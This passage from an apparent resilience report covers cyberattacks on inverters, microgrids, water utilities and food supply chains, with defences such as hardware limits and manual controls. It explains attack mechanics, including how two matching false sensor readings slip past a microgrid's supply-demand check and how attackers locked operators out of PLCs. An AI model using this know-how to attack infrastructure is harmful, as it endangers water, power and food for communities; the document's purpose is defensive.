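The figures are hard to reconcile. Forescout's estimate involves less than twice the power lost in France but a frequency drop about eight times as large. That could happen if the grid had already used up its fast reserves, but it shouldn't be taken as typical. DNV withheld its detailed scenarios for security reasons, so outsiders can't check the 3 GW figure. All these estimates concern actual output, while manufacturers' totals are for full sun, and switching off solar panels at night would remove no power from the grid.

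DNV was more worried about voltage. If many inverters suddenly switched between supplying and absorbing reactive power, the voltage could swing fast enough to disconnect nearby generators. DNV could not say how well existing controls would handle this. The Iberian blackout, which happened the same month DNV's report came out, makes the concern more credible because rising voltage disconnected one plant after another without any attack.

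### Suspicious parts and limits on suppliers

A manufacturer could also misuse its access, or a government could force it to. Concern grew in 2025, when Reuters reported that US energy officials had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters. Such a device might bypass the owner's firewall. The report relied on anonymous sources, as Canary Media's *Trump admin bans ‘new’ foreign-made inverters. What does that mean?* points out, and DW knows of no case in which anyone used Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid. The devices are a reason to inspect equipment, but the public evidence doesn't establish what they were for.

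In Lithuania, manufacturers from countries the government considers high-risk may not remotely control solar, wind or storage systems larger than 100 kilowatts, but owners can still buy their products and have another company maintain them. The rules have covered new systems since May 2025 and existing ones since May 2026, and some older systems need new equipment to comply, according to IEA's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026). The 100,000 solar roofs in the earlier example would fall outside the rules because each produces only five kilowatts.

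The European Union has so far used its budget to discourage the use of high-risk inverters. In April 2026 the European Commission issued guidance against funding projects that use inverters from high-risk suppliers, according to pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers* (2026). The guidance applies to suppliers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and also covers battery projects, according to ESS News' *EU funding ban on high-risk inverters*. Projects at an advanced stage had a transition period until November 1. The Commission refused to extend it despite warnings from investors and the renewable energy industry, according to Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026).

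These limits apply to public money and don't stop a household from buying a Chinese inverter. The policy may still change. *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026) describes a September draft that would name companies instead of countries. In October, a group advising the Commission recommended restrictions in every part of the solar market, including small plug-in panels, according to *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026).

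In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission restricted new foreign-made inverter models in July 2026. In August it narrowed the rule to grid-connected inverters that have, or can accept, parts for remote communication, as explained in Troutman Pepper Locke's *FCC Modifies Covered List Entry for Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026).

The IEA estimates that avoiding high-risk suppliers adds just under 2% to the cost of a large European solar project. It adds 3–4% to the cost of a small system with ordinary inverters and around 20% with more expensive ones, including those that also manage a battery. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects the EU restrictions to reduce solar and storage installations by 3% between 2027 and 2030, according to *EU restrictions on inverters could cut European solar deployment* (2026).

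Restricting manufacturers by country makes most sense against deliberate misuse. SolarPower Europe's assessment rated that risk as high even after existing EU cybersecurity rules take effect, because a foreign government could force a manufacturer to ignore them. But these restrictions don't remove ordinary flaws, which Forescout found in German as well as Chinese products. More than a dozen manufacturers, including Western ones, each control well over 3 GW. Limiting how much power any one company can switch off would deal with both problems.

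### False data in a microgrid

An attacker can also misdirect a microgrid without sending it commands, by falsifying the measurements its controller uses. The controller can then issue harmful commands while working as designed. The survey *Smart Grid* (2022) describes research in which false readings made a solar inverter change its voltage, frequency and power output.

Suppose the imaginary town is running as an island at night. Demand is 1,000 kilowatts (kW), of which the generator supplies 600 kW and the battery 400 kW. The controller compares total supply with total demand to catch bad readings.

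| | True value | One false reading | Two matching false readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 600 kW | 800 kW | 800 kW |
| Battery | 400 kW | 400 kW | 200 kW |
| Total supply | 1,000 kW | 1,200 kW | 1,000 kW |
| Measured demand | 1,000 kW | 1,000 kW | 1,000 kW |
| Does the check detect a problem? | No problem exists | Yes | No |

In the last column the totals agree, but the controller's figure for the battery's drain is half the actual rate. A full 4-megawatt-hour battery will be empty in 10 hours, while the controller's estimate is 20. If the controller uses that estimate to decide when to start a second generator, the town may lose power before it starts.

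Another measurement, such as the battery's charge gauge, can reveal that the readings are false. The gauge would fall twice as fast as they imply, so the attacker would have to falsify it as well. This helps only if the gauge's reading reaches the controller by a separate route. If every measurement passes through one gateway, an attacker who takes over the gateway can make them all agree.

False data about the main grid can also keep a controller from disconnecting when the grid is unhealthy, or cause it to cut off customers when the grid hasn't failed. The droop and local control rules described earlier reduce this danger because they don't depend on the controller. In the town, the battery inverter could start the second generator through a direct wire when the battery runs low, even if the controller has false data.

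### Which weaknesses to remove first

Cheap measures that keep most attackers out should come first. Later measures limit what an attacker can do after getting in, but they make devices less convenient to use or reduce the services those devices provide to the grid.

**Internet exposure.** Owners should take equipment and its login pages off the public internet and have staff connect through one secure gateway that requires a second proof of identity. That gateway also needs prompt updates. In a May 2023 campaign against 22 Danish energy companies, attackers broke in by exploiting a flaw in the firewalls themselves. CERT Polska recommends trusting a private mobile network no more than the internet, blocking contact between the devices on it, and allowing only the connections each site needs. The main drawback is slower service, because an outside engineer can no longer log in from any computer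 and may have to drive to an unmanned site.

**Shared credentials.** Every device should have its own password, so that one stolen password doesn't open 30 sites. This would have helped in Poland, where the computers with their own passwords survived the attack. CISA's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* advises operators to make their suppliers and installers change default passwords too. If every device has its own password, a company with ten devices at each of 50 substations must manage 500 passwords. It also needs a copy that staff can reach when the office network is down, or they could be locked out of the devices they need to repair.

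**Cloud command rights.** Most outside companies need to read data from an inverter more often than they need to control it. Owners can give them read-only access and approve each command or settings change separately. The German turbine manufacturer Nordex and the German service provider Deutsche Windtechnik cut their remote connections to wind farms after attacks in spring 2022, and the farms kept running. Earlier that year, an attack on a satellite network had cut off remote monitoring and control of many German wind farms that had no backup link. Owners should therefore test what happens when the connection is lost before relying on this remedy.

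This remedy sacrifices more grid services than the first two. A virtual power plant can't sell flexibility from batteries it can't control, and grid operators increasingly need to turn solar output down on sunny days with low demand. For this reason, a German law of February 2025 requires solar systems above 100 kilowatts to have remote control. One compromise is to send such commands through a regulated local operator and give the manufacturer read-only access. Germany plans to route some commands to household devices through secure smart meters. For large plants that already have untrusted inverters, PV Tech describes adding stronger firewalls instead of replacing the inverters.

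**Unsigned updates.** A digital signature lets a device check that an update came from its manufacturer. Some of the Polish controllers could check signatures, but none of their owners had turned the feature on, and a flaw would have let attackers bypass it anyway. Signatures don't help if attackers take over the manufacturer or a government pressures it, so operators still need to try each update at a few sites first. Signature checks also prevent owners from installing anyone else's software, even if the manufacturer goes out of business.

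Blocking all updates from a distrusted manufacturer can make devices less secure, because known flaws go unpatched. The US rule therefore allows security updates for older foreign-made inverters until at least January 2029, according to Stoel Rives' *It Happened*.

**Physical limits on unsafe commands.** The last defense is to stop a device from obeying a dangerous command, even one from someone with the right password. For example, an inverter could reduce its output gradually over ten minutes after any remote order to shut down. If attackers ordered 3 GW of inverters to shut down, the grid would then lose 5 MW per second instead of all 3 GW at once, and operators would have time to start other plants. The limit has to be in hardware, or in settings that nobody can change remotely, or the attacker will remove it first.

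Inverters sometimes have to act within a second to steady the grid, so slowing their responses would make them less useful for this. Designers can avoid most of that loss by slowing only remote commands and letting inverters react quickly to the frequency and voltage they measure themselves.

Fixed limits are also hard to correct. If the grid operator needed new voltage settings on 100,000 rooftop inverters, 50 installers who each updated eight a day would take 250 working days. Allowing remote changes within a narrow safe range would avoid most of those visits, but someone has to work out that range before the inverters are installed.

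## Keeping water running when controls are attacked

The United States already divides its drinking water supply among over 153,000 systems, by GAO's count. About 50,000 are community systems, which serve people's homes, and 91% of those serve small and rural communities, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *Nearly 100 small water utilities seek free cybersecurity monitoring* (2026). Most of the others supply places such as schools and campsites. A wave of cyberattacks in July 2026 gives some idea of how well this arrangement resists attack, though nobody designed it for that purpose.

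### The July 2026 campaign

Federal agencies had seen similar attacks for months. The FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a group that had been disrupting internet-connected controllers since at least March. A July 22 update added that the group had disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe without operators noticing.

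Four days later the attacks reached Minnesota, where hackers targeted more than 30 community water systems on July 26 and 27, according to SecurityWeek's *Water Sector Cyberattacks Reportedly Hit at Least 12 States*. By July 30 utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI. In August CISA said it had observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems in July. The most common target was a programmable logic controller (PLC) wired directly to a cellular modem, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026).

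Utilities use these modems to communicate with distant pumps and tanks. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that many utilities had no firewall between the modem and the internet, and that some controllers still had their default passwords. A login had kept the attacker out of the control system in Monterrey, but these utilities often had no real barrier.

FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports that the attackers then changed the controllers' network addresses, so the utilities' own computers could no longer find them, and set new passwords that locked operators out. Utilities lost the ability to monitor equipment and sometimes to control it. At least one organization also found altered control programs at several sites.

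The reported effects included flooding and loss of pressure. Pressure normally pushes water out through any leaks in the pipes, but when it drops, untreated groundwater can seep in. Some utilities therefore told customers to boil their water.

When a pump stopped at a treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota, the city asked its about 1,700 residents to save water and drew on a storage tank. Workers then took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*). The most damaging attack was in Georgia, where hackers locked out operators and shut down a pump station. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, rated that attack "medium" and every other attack in its count lower, according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American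 Water Infrastructure* (2026).

CSIS counted 55 attacks in nine states, 36 of them in Minnesota. Small Wars Journal suggests that the attackers may have chosen Minnesota for its political importance in an election year. Another possible explanation is that many towns there used the same contractor or equipment. The FBI and EPA noted that several victims had similar network setups provided by third parties, though they did not name a state. Minnesota was also the first state to report attacks and may have looked harder for them.

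The July lockouts are not clear evidence about AI-enabled attacks, because they took little skill and the FBI and EPA do not mention AI in their notice. The AI-written scripts in advisory AA26-231A were for Siemens controllers, while the FBI had seen the lockouts only on Rockwell Automation controllers. However, an AI model could easily repeat an attack this simple at many more sites.

### Who was responsible

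US intelligence agencies were confident in August that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps was behind the campaign, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026). They had not formally attributed it, partly because they had not determined which group within the Guard carried it out. President Trump said he did not think Iran was responsible.

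CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* reports that CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to the Guard, claimed responsibility. But on August 12 McLaughlin reported that the group had not claimed responsibility. A claim would prove little anyway, because Iranian hackers often exaggerate what they have done, as CSIS points out.

On November 30, the security research team Unit 42 reported that CyberAv3ngers had spent 18 months building a network of servers to reach exposed controllers from several manufacturers, according to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026). The group's targets included American water utilities and the British energy sector. This shows that the group had the means to carry out the July attacks, but not that it did.

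### Break-ins at suppliers

On July 31, while utilities were still dealing with the lockouts, Micro-Comm, a Kansas company that makes PLCs for wastewater plants, discovered that it had been hacked. A ransomware group called Barracuda claimed responsibility and on August 6 posted what it said were nearly 850,000 of the company's files. *Hack of water sector supplier draws FBI scrutiny* (Vicens, 2026) reports that the breach was apparently unrelated to the July campaign. Barracuda says it works for profit and has no government sponsor.

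Jim Cote, a co-owner of Micro-Comm, told Vicens that the files contained no customer passwords and nothing about the company's ability to access its devices remotely. They did include customers' names and product diagrams. Tom Hegel of the security firm SentinelOne said the release did not mean that hackers had entered any water system, but he said the information could help them in the long term.

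AI makes such a leak more useful to attackers. A person who spent one minute on each of the 850,000 files would need about seven years of full-time work, while an AI model could sort them much faster, as one did with the data stolen in Mexico. Attackers could then have tried to use what the files revealed against the company's control systems, about 200 of which were accessible from the internet in the United States.

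In September, a study by the security company SpyCloud found another shared weakness. It found signs of infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords, at 1,787 of about 10,000 US water organizations. One infected device held logins for 167 separate customers of a utility metering service, according to *Another worry for water systems* (Starks, 2026). A metering login may not give any control over pumps, but that one computer could have exposed 167 utilities with separate pipes and managers.

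### Local damage from a shared method

The July campaign supports the claim that separate units limit physical damage. Braham's pipes don't connect to those of the other towns hackers attacked, so its stopped pump could not lower water pressure in those towns. A cascade like the Iberian blackout could not follow, because most water systems have no equivalent of the grid's shared frequency.

It also shows how little separate ownership slows an attacker. Dozens of city councils had bought and managed their own equipment, but the same few steps worked against one after another. Although the attackers reached only a small share of the country's systems, this may have more to do with how many controllers were exposed, or how many the attackers chose to disrupt, than with decentralization.

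Utilities may not know that they share a weakness. CISA (2026) warned that contractors and vendors had installed some of the modems without documenting them, and that routine security scans could miss them. Before counting its sites as independent, a utility should therefore ask its contractors to list every connection they have installed.

### Why manual operation mattered so much

According to the FBI and EPA, the harm at each utility depended partly on what the controller did and partly on whether staff could switch to manual operation. If a controller only reports the level in a tank, someone can drive out and check the tank when the controller is lost, but losing one that runs a pump may stop the water until someone starts the pump another way.

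Two New Jersey water utilities lost their automated systems but switched to manual operation and had no interruption in service (Katersky, 2026, *NJ water utilities hit by cyberattacks with suspected link to Iran*). Alpena Township in Michigan lost remote monitoring but kept its water and sewer service (DysruptionHub, *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack*). CSIS credits manual controls and backup water with preventing flooding and contamination, but the FBI received reports of flooding, so these measures can't have worked everywhere.

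Whether staff can run a pump manually depends on how its controls are wired. Many pumps have a switch marked "hand", "off" and "auto". On an older panel, the "hand" position usually connects power straight to the motor. On some newer ones, it only sends a signal to the PLC, so an attacker who controls the PLC can block it. A designer can check the wiring diagram to see which type a pump has, and regular drills will show whether staff can run the pumps by hand.

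### How long a tank lasts

Storage gives workers time to reach a stopped pump. It works best on a tower or hill, because water then flows to the taps by gravity, without power or a controller. Water stored at ground level still needs a pump. A tank 30 meters above the taps supplies them at about 3 bar, a normal household pressure.

A town of 10,000 people who each use 400 liters a day needs 4,000 cubic meters of water a day, so a full 3,000-cubic-meter tank lasts 18 hours. If everyone cuts back to 50 liters a day, enough for drinking, cooking and basic washing, the town needs only 500 cubic meters a day and the tank lasts six days.

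That is longer than the four-day outage in the one-site case, but the calculation assumes that the tank is full, everyone starts saving immediately, and the pipes don't leak.

| Situation | How long the water lasts |
|---|---|
| Full tank, 400 liters each | 18 hours |
| Full tank, 50 liters each | 6 days |
| Tank two-thirds full, 50 liters each | 4 days |
| Full tank, 50 liters each after 12 hours at 400 | 2.5 days |
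| Full tank, 50 liters each, pipes leaking 500 cubic meters a day | 3 days |

If the tank starts two-thirds full and residents take 12 hours to begin cutting back, it will be empty by then. The warning therefore has to go out early, by a method that doesn't depend on phones or the utility's network. Staff can also close valves by hand to cut off large users that can wait, such as car washes.

The town can protect part of its supply by placing the tank's normal outlet a third of the way up. The last 1,000 cubic meters then stay in the tank until someone opens a lower valve. That would give each resident 50 liters a day for two days, or the town could send it only to the hospital and a few public taps.

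A bigger tank helps only up to a point. At 50 liters per person per day, the town would need 5,000 cubic meters for the ten-day outage in the design basis and 10,500 for the three-week one. The larger tank would hold more than two and a half days of normal supply, and disinfectant fades as water stands. For long outages, keeping the pumps running makes more sense.

### Power for the pumps

Pumping a rationed supply takes surprisingly little energy. In kilowatt-hours, the energy needed to lift V cubic meters of water through h meters is

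Energy = 9.81 × V × h / (3,600 × η)

where η is the efficiency of the pump and motor. Lifting 500 cubic meters by 60 meters at 60% efficiency takes about 136 kilowatt-hours. At the rate of fuel use assumed earlier, a diesel generator would burn 37 liters a day, or about 770 liters in three weeks. The full 4,000 cubic meters would take eight times as much. Treatment equipment and long pipelines add to these figures.

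A small generator at the well may be a better investment than a connection to a large microgrid. The generator has to be powerful enough to start the pump's motor, and staff should be able to connect it without using the plant's control network.

Running the pump by hand takes more labor than fuel. Suppose the pump delivers 250 cubic meters an hour and the tank is half full. If the pump runs at night, when the town uses only 50 cubic meters an hour, the tank overflows in seven and a half hours. If the pump is off in the morning, when the town uses 300 cubic meters an hour, the tank empties in five hours. So someone has to check the tank about five times a day.

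A utility with ten such stations, each needing half an hour per visit including travel, would have 25 hours of work a day and would need four people on eight-hour shifts. Cavendish, Vermont, has two operators for its water and wastewater. A small utility might manage a day of manual operation but not the ten days assumed for an attack on many similar sites.

A float switch connected directly to a pump's starter can turn the pump on and off as the water level changes, without any computer. A mechanical valve that closes when the tank is full provides a second protection against overflow. Both cost little compared with extra staff, but they can stick after years without use, so someone has to test them.

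Operators usually have less time to respond when wastewater pumps fail. A pit with 30 cubic meters of spare room overflows in an hour and a half if sewage arrives at 20 cubic meters an hour. Wastewater pumping stations should therefore be the first to get float switches and standby power.

### Valves and chemicals

Motor-driven valves need a handwheel so that staff can move them when the controller doesn't respond. They also need a limit on how fast the motor can turn them, because closing a large valve suddenly sends a surge of pressure through the pipe, which can burst it. Chris Hughes, one of the Cavendish operators, told McLaughlin that he had come to worry that hackers could do damage through sudden pressure changes. Gears that make the valve close slowly, whatever command it receives, greatly reduce that risk.

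Chemical dosing needs a similar limit. The FBI and CISA describe a malicious program that kept a controller working but overrode the instructions that held equipment within safe limits, so a maximum dose set in software may not be reliable. A pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose is a safer limit.

Suppose the town adds 2 milligrams of chlorine to each liter of water, which comes to 8 kilograms a day for 4,000 cubic meters. If the pump can deliver at most 12 kilograms a day, an attacker who runs it at full speed raises the dose to 3 milligrams per liter, still below the US limit of 4.

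That protection disappears when the town rations its water. At 500 cubic meters a day, 12 kilograms of chlorine gives 24 milligrams per liter, six times the limit. The town could keep a second dosing pump that delivers at most 1.5 kilograms a day, and connect only that one during rationing. It could instead refill a small chemical tank by hand each day, so that an attacker can never release more than the tank holds. Either pump also needs a flow switch that cuts its power when no water is moving.

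None of these limits stops an attacker from turning the dosing pump off. Operators need a hand test kit to detect this and a way to add disinfectant manually until they regain control.

### Emergency links and on-site treatment

A pipe from a neighboring town can supply water when a town's own plant fails. Under rationing, the town needs only about 6 liters a second, which would raise demand on a neighbor of the same size by an eighth. The pipe loses most of its value if both towns use the same controllers and contractor, because one attack could then disable both plants.

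The towns should keep the valve between them closed and operate it by hand, so that contamination or a burst pipe in one system doesn't affect the other. They don't need to connect their control systems, because they can arrange by phone for someone at each end to open the valve.

Hospitals and other large users can install their own wells and treatment equipment. This protects them from a failure at the town's plant, but each site then needs a trained operator, regular water tests and a supply of chemicals. The equipment will probably include a PLC, which needs the same protection as the town's. On-site treatment is therefore practical for a hospital with maintenance staff but hard to justify for individual houses.

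Reusing water can also keep a tank from running dry as soon. A building can treat water from its sinks and showers and use it to flush toilets. But it still needs a source of new water, and when people ration water, there is less to reuse.

### Separate small utilities or merged ones

The July attacks strengthened an old argument that the United States has too many small water utilities. If ten neighboring towns merged their utilities, they could form one organization but keep their separate wells and pipes, or they could also connect their pipes and rely on one large treatment plant. The table compares both options with leaving the utilities as they are.

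| | Separate utilities | One organization, separate pipes | One connected system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing | One or two operators in each town | Operators can cover for each other | The same, with fewer plants to run |
| Water quality | Each town needs its own expertise | Shared specialists and laboratory | Shared expertise, but one treatment failure can affect every town |
| Cost | Each town pays its own fixed costs | Shared fixed costs and few new pipes | Shared fixed costs, but expensive pipes between towns |
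| Cyberattack | Weak defenses, small loss from each break-in | Better defenses, but a shared login could reach every town | The same, and losing the main plant could stop all the water |

The evidence on water quality favors larger or better-supported systems. In *National trends in drinking water quality violations*, Allaire, Wu and Lall (2018) studied 17,900 American community water systems from 1982 to 2015. Health-related violations were substantially more common in rural areas, while systems that bought their water from another supplier tended to comply. A small town could get part of this benefit by buying water and still keep its own utility. But rural systems differ from urban ones in more than size, so the study doesn't show how much a merger would improve a particular town's water.

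The evidence on cyber defense is less clear. More than 70% of the water systems that EPA had inspected since September 2023 failed to comply with requirements meant to reduce the risk of attacks, according to techyes' *Cyberattack drinking water epa inspection enforcement alert*. That figure doesn't separate small utilities from large ones.

NAWC (2026), which represents private water companies, says more than 90% of its members have comprehensive cybersecurity plans, while many utilities lack basic protections. Its members stand to gain if towns sell or merge their utilities, and having a plan doesn't guarantee good defenses.

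The July campaign doesn't clearly support the case for large utilities either. CISA found that attackers targeted utilities of all sizes, and the most damaging attack hit a suburban county outside Atlanta. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which supplies about 135,000 people, was largely protected because it had chosen not to connect its control system to the internet. A town of 500 could make the same choice. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had kept such technology out of his system because he could not afford to keep it secure.

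The cheapest fixes cost far less than merging water systems. After hackers attacked the modems linking its plant to remote PLCs, the city of Algonac, Michigan, approved an $8,850 upgrade (Topping, 2026, *Algonac, Michigan, water plant hit in cyberattack on cellular modems*). In a town of 10,000, that would be less than a dollar per resident. If a pipeline costs $500,000 per kilometer, connecting the same town to a plant 15 kilometers away would cost $750 per resident. Security alone would rarely justify that cost, though the need to replace a failing treatment plant might.

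Many small utilities still need help with the cheap fixes. Axios' *Cyberattacks target water systems in at least 12 states* (2026) notes that local governments run most water utilities, so cybersecurity competes for money with schools and transportation. Utilities can share experts without merging. The National Rural Water Association's Water Watch Center offers free monitoring, and nearly 100 utilities in 26 states contacted it between August and late November. That equals only about 0.2% of the country's small and rural community systems. Jake Braun, who helps run the project, told McLaughlin that it would eventually need federal money.

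Minimum cybersecurity standards are another option. In 2023 EPA told states to check the cybersecurity of water systems, but Arkansas, Iowa, Missouri and industry groups including the American Water Works Association sued. After a court halted the rule, EPA withdrew it. The association now supports a bill that would create an independent body to write minimum requirements under EPA's oversight.

Officials knew of no related attacks in Indiana, Maryland or New York, which all have recent laws requiring water utilities to assess their cyber risks. This is weak evidence that the laws work. If attackers had picked 12 of the 50 states at random, there would be a 43% chance of missing all three.

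For towns close enough to share staff, one organization running separate pipe networks seems the best of the three arrangements, because it improves the defenses without making every town depend on one plant. This holds only if the organization keeps the towns' control systems apart, with a different login for each and no connection between them. It also needs someone near each town who can run the pumps by hand, since a campaign like July's could require the shared staff in ten towns on the same morning.

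## Keeping food available when supply systems are attacked

An attack on food supply takes longer to hurt people than an attack on power or water, unless it spoils the food itself. A city that loses power goes dark immediately, and its taps may run dry within a day, but most households have something to eat for several days. Flour, rice and tinned food can be stored without electricity, running water or control systems.

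### Where the chain from farm to shop breaks

The table shows what usually happens at each step when one thing it depends on fails.

| Step | Computers | Payments | Refrigeration | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | Field work continues, but milking robots stop | Sales continue on credit | Milk spoils in days | Tractors and grain dryers stop |
| Factory | Automated lines stop | Sales continue on credit | Meat and dairy lines stop | Deliveries stop |
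| Warehouse | Staff can't find stock or see orders | Sales continue on credit | Chilled and frozen stock spoils | Trucks stop |
| Shop | Reordering stops, and tills may too | Only cash works | Chilled and frozen stock spoils | Shelves empty |

Warehouses depend heavily on their computers because staff often put each pallet in whatever space is free, and only a database records where it went. If a warehouse with 20,000 pallets loses that database, ten workers identifying one pallet every ten seconds each would need about five and a half hours to rebuild the list. A printout from the night before would save most of that time.

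Shops keep little spare stock. A shop with four days of stock will be empty in two if worried customers buy twice as much as usual. A till failure can also close a shop that still has plenty of food. In July 2021 the Swedish chain Coop shut most of its roughly 800 stores because attackers had disabled its tills through software that one of its suppliers used.

### Attacks on food companies

| Target | What failed | Size | Duration |
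|---|---|---|---|
| JBS, meat processor, 2021 | Computers at slaughterhouses | About a fifth of US beef capacity | About four days |
| United Natural Foods, wholesaler, 2025 | Ordering and warehouse systems | Supplier to over 30,000 locations | About three weeks |
| Ahold Delhaize, grocer, 2026 | Online orders, warehouses, in-store pricing | Most of its US and European brands | Over a week for online orders |
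| French supermarkets, 2026 | Refrigeration | 700 stores | One night, with shortages for days |

JBS, the world's largest meat company, found ransomware on its servers on May 30, 2021. It closed all its US beef plants and paused work in Australia, but had every plant running again by June 3. The company paid the attackers $11 million. It said it lost less than one day's production, so the attack had little effect on shoppers.

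United Natural Foods took longer to recover. It discovered the intrusion on June 5, 2025, and restored its main ordering systems about three weeks later. Some shops had empty shelves in the meantime. The company estimated that it lost $350 million to $400 million in sales. That is four or five days of normal business, which means staff kept most of the food moving with manual workarounds. Shoppers probably lost less than the company did, because some shops could buy from other wholesalers.

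The disruption at Ahold Delhaize began on October 11, 2026. It affected distribution centers and in-store prices, though it was unclear whether the attack or the company's own precautions caused these problems (Martin, 2026, *Cyber incident hits grocery stores in US, Netherlands and Belgium*). Five American chains lost their websites and apps (Topping, 2026, *Ahold Delhaize cyber incident disrupts grocery orders across the East Coast*). Stores stayed open throughout. A week later, American online shopping was still down, and the Dutch chain Albert Heijn did not expect to resume home deliveries until October 23 (Martin, 2026, *Ahold Delhaize confirms 'malicious actions' behind cyber outages affecting grocery brands*).

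Most customers could get around the failure by going to a shop, but some people cannot do that. One housebound Stop & Shop customer complained online that they had no information about a delivery due that week.

### The attack on French refrigerators

On the same night, attackers gained access to the refrigeration controllers of supermarkets across France and used the defrost function to warm the food. Defrosting normally warms the equipment briefly to melt ice. The attackers made it run continuously with a target of 50°C, according to Xinhua's *France : plusieurs centaines de supermarchés touchés par une cyberattaque* (2026). Prosecutors later counted 700 affected supermarkets, and the French cybersecurity agency reported at least 15 fires, according to ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026). A second wave in November hit more than 100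 sites across Europe. Staff at some French blood banks had to move blood to other cold stores.

Early reports cited by Xinhua put the cost at several million euros, while Novaknown's *Hackers Cooked French Supermarket Fridges Through Controllers Danfoss Stopped Patching Years Ago* (2026) quotes the head of Intermarché, one of the chains, as saying "tens of millions". The higher figure is plausible, since €20 million would be about €29,000 for each of the 700 stores.

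France blamed two units of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and said they had used front groups, including CyberAv3ngers. That name was also mentioned after the July attacks on American waterworks. Iran called the accusation "baseless and biased".

The first reports concerned controllers made by the Danish manufacturer Danfoss. *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* (Poireault, 2026) says stores with another brand, Dixell, soon reported the same trouble. At one store near Bordeaux, the attackers changed freezer settings from −22°C to 150°C, and a technician saw several settings change every second. That speed suggests automation, but an ordinary script can do it without AI. Amir Preminger of the security firm Claroty told Poireault that the attack was deliberate but not sophisticated.

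The attackers could reach controllers of both brands, so buying from a second manufacturer did not protect these stores. Over 1,300 French refrigeration dashboards had been open to the internet for months, more than half the world's total, and 85% ran outdated software, according to *Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français*, an article on the technology site Developpez.com. Danfoss had stopped updating most of its affected models in 2016 or 2021. Xinhua reported that independent butchers might also have lost stock, so small shops were not clearly safer.

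Backup power does not protect against this kind of attack, because the heaters use the same supply as the cooling. A store also cannot count on the several hours that a closed freezer normally stays cold after a power cut. Staff may get no warning. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* that Claroty's researchers had shown earlier that a hacked Danfoss controller could stop cooling while it reported normal temperatures. Nobody has established whether the October attackers used the flaws that Claroty found.

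Two inexpensive devices would have prevented much of the loss. A separate thermometer with its own alarm shows staff the true temperature, and a mechanical thermostat can cut power to the defrost heater when the cabinet gets too warm. European rules require time-stamped temperature records and an alarm, which gives stores a good reason to connect their refrigerators, but read-only access, as suggested earlier for solar inverters, would be enough for both.

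### Four remedies people call local food

People who want "local food" as a defense may mean any of four things, and each one helps with a different failure.

| Remedy | Helps most when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Growing nearby | Trade stops for a season or longer | The local harvest fails, or farms lack fuel and fertilizer |
| Storing nearby | Deliveries stop for days or weeks | The outage outlasts the stock |
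| Several suppliers | One company or region fails | All of them share a weakness, or the others have no spare capacity |
| Distribution by hand | Computers and payments fail | There is no food nearby to distribute |

The attacks above left companies with food they could not process, find, deliver or keep cold, but destroyed no crops. Growing more food near cities would have done little for United Natural Foods' customers, while printed stock lists and a second wholesaler would have helped them directly.

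### How many people nearby farms could feed

In *Local food crop production can fulfil the needs of less than one-third of the population*, Kinnunen, Guillaume and colleagues (2020) calculated the shortest distance over which the world's people could get six types of crop, using a model that matched places where each crop is grown with places where it is eaten. The results describe what is geographically possible, not where food comes from today.

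| Crop | Share of world population that could get it from within 100 km |
|---|---|
| Rice | 28% |
| Wheat and other temperate cereals | 27% |
| Pulses, such as beans and lentils | 27% |
| Tropical cereals, such as millet | 22% |
| Maize and tropical roots | 11–16% |

Kinnunen and colleagues estimated that 26% to 64% of people, depending on the crop, would need supplies from more than 1,000 kilometers away. Higher yields and less waste would shorten the distances, especially in Africa and Asia, but they concluded that the world would still need long supply chains. The study assumes that people keep eating the same crops. In an emergency, people could switch from wheat to potatoes, for example, so the study may underestimate how many could survive on nearby food.

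Boyd and Wilson (2025) allowed for such a switch in *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*. They studied Palmerston North, a New Zealand city of about 90,000 people, close to the median size for the world's cities. They used satellite images to estimate how much land inside the city, including lawns and parks, could grow food. They also looked for the crops that would supply enough energy and protein from the least land.

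Land inside the city could feed about 20% of the residents. In a normal climate, feeding the rest would take about 1,140 hectares of potatoes just outside the city. Another 110 hectares of canola could provide biodiesel for the farm machinery. After a nuclear war that darkened the sky, the best crops to grow outside the city would be mostly wheat, with a small amount of carrots.

This is encouraging for a small city in fertile, rainy country. It is much less informative about Phoenix or Cairo, where water is scarce, or about a metropolis of 20 million people. The city would also need seed potatoes, tools, thousands of people willing to dig up their lawns, and enough other food to last until the first harvest. Even the three-week outage in the design basis would end before a newly planted field produced much food.

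### A month of wheat for 100,000 people

To compare storing food with growing it, suppose a city of 100,000 people gets all its calories from wheat. Each person needs 2,100 kilocalories a day, and wheat contains about 3,400 kilocalories per kilogram.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat for one day | 100,000 × 2,100 ÷ 3,400,000 | About 62 tonnes |
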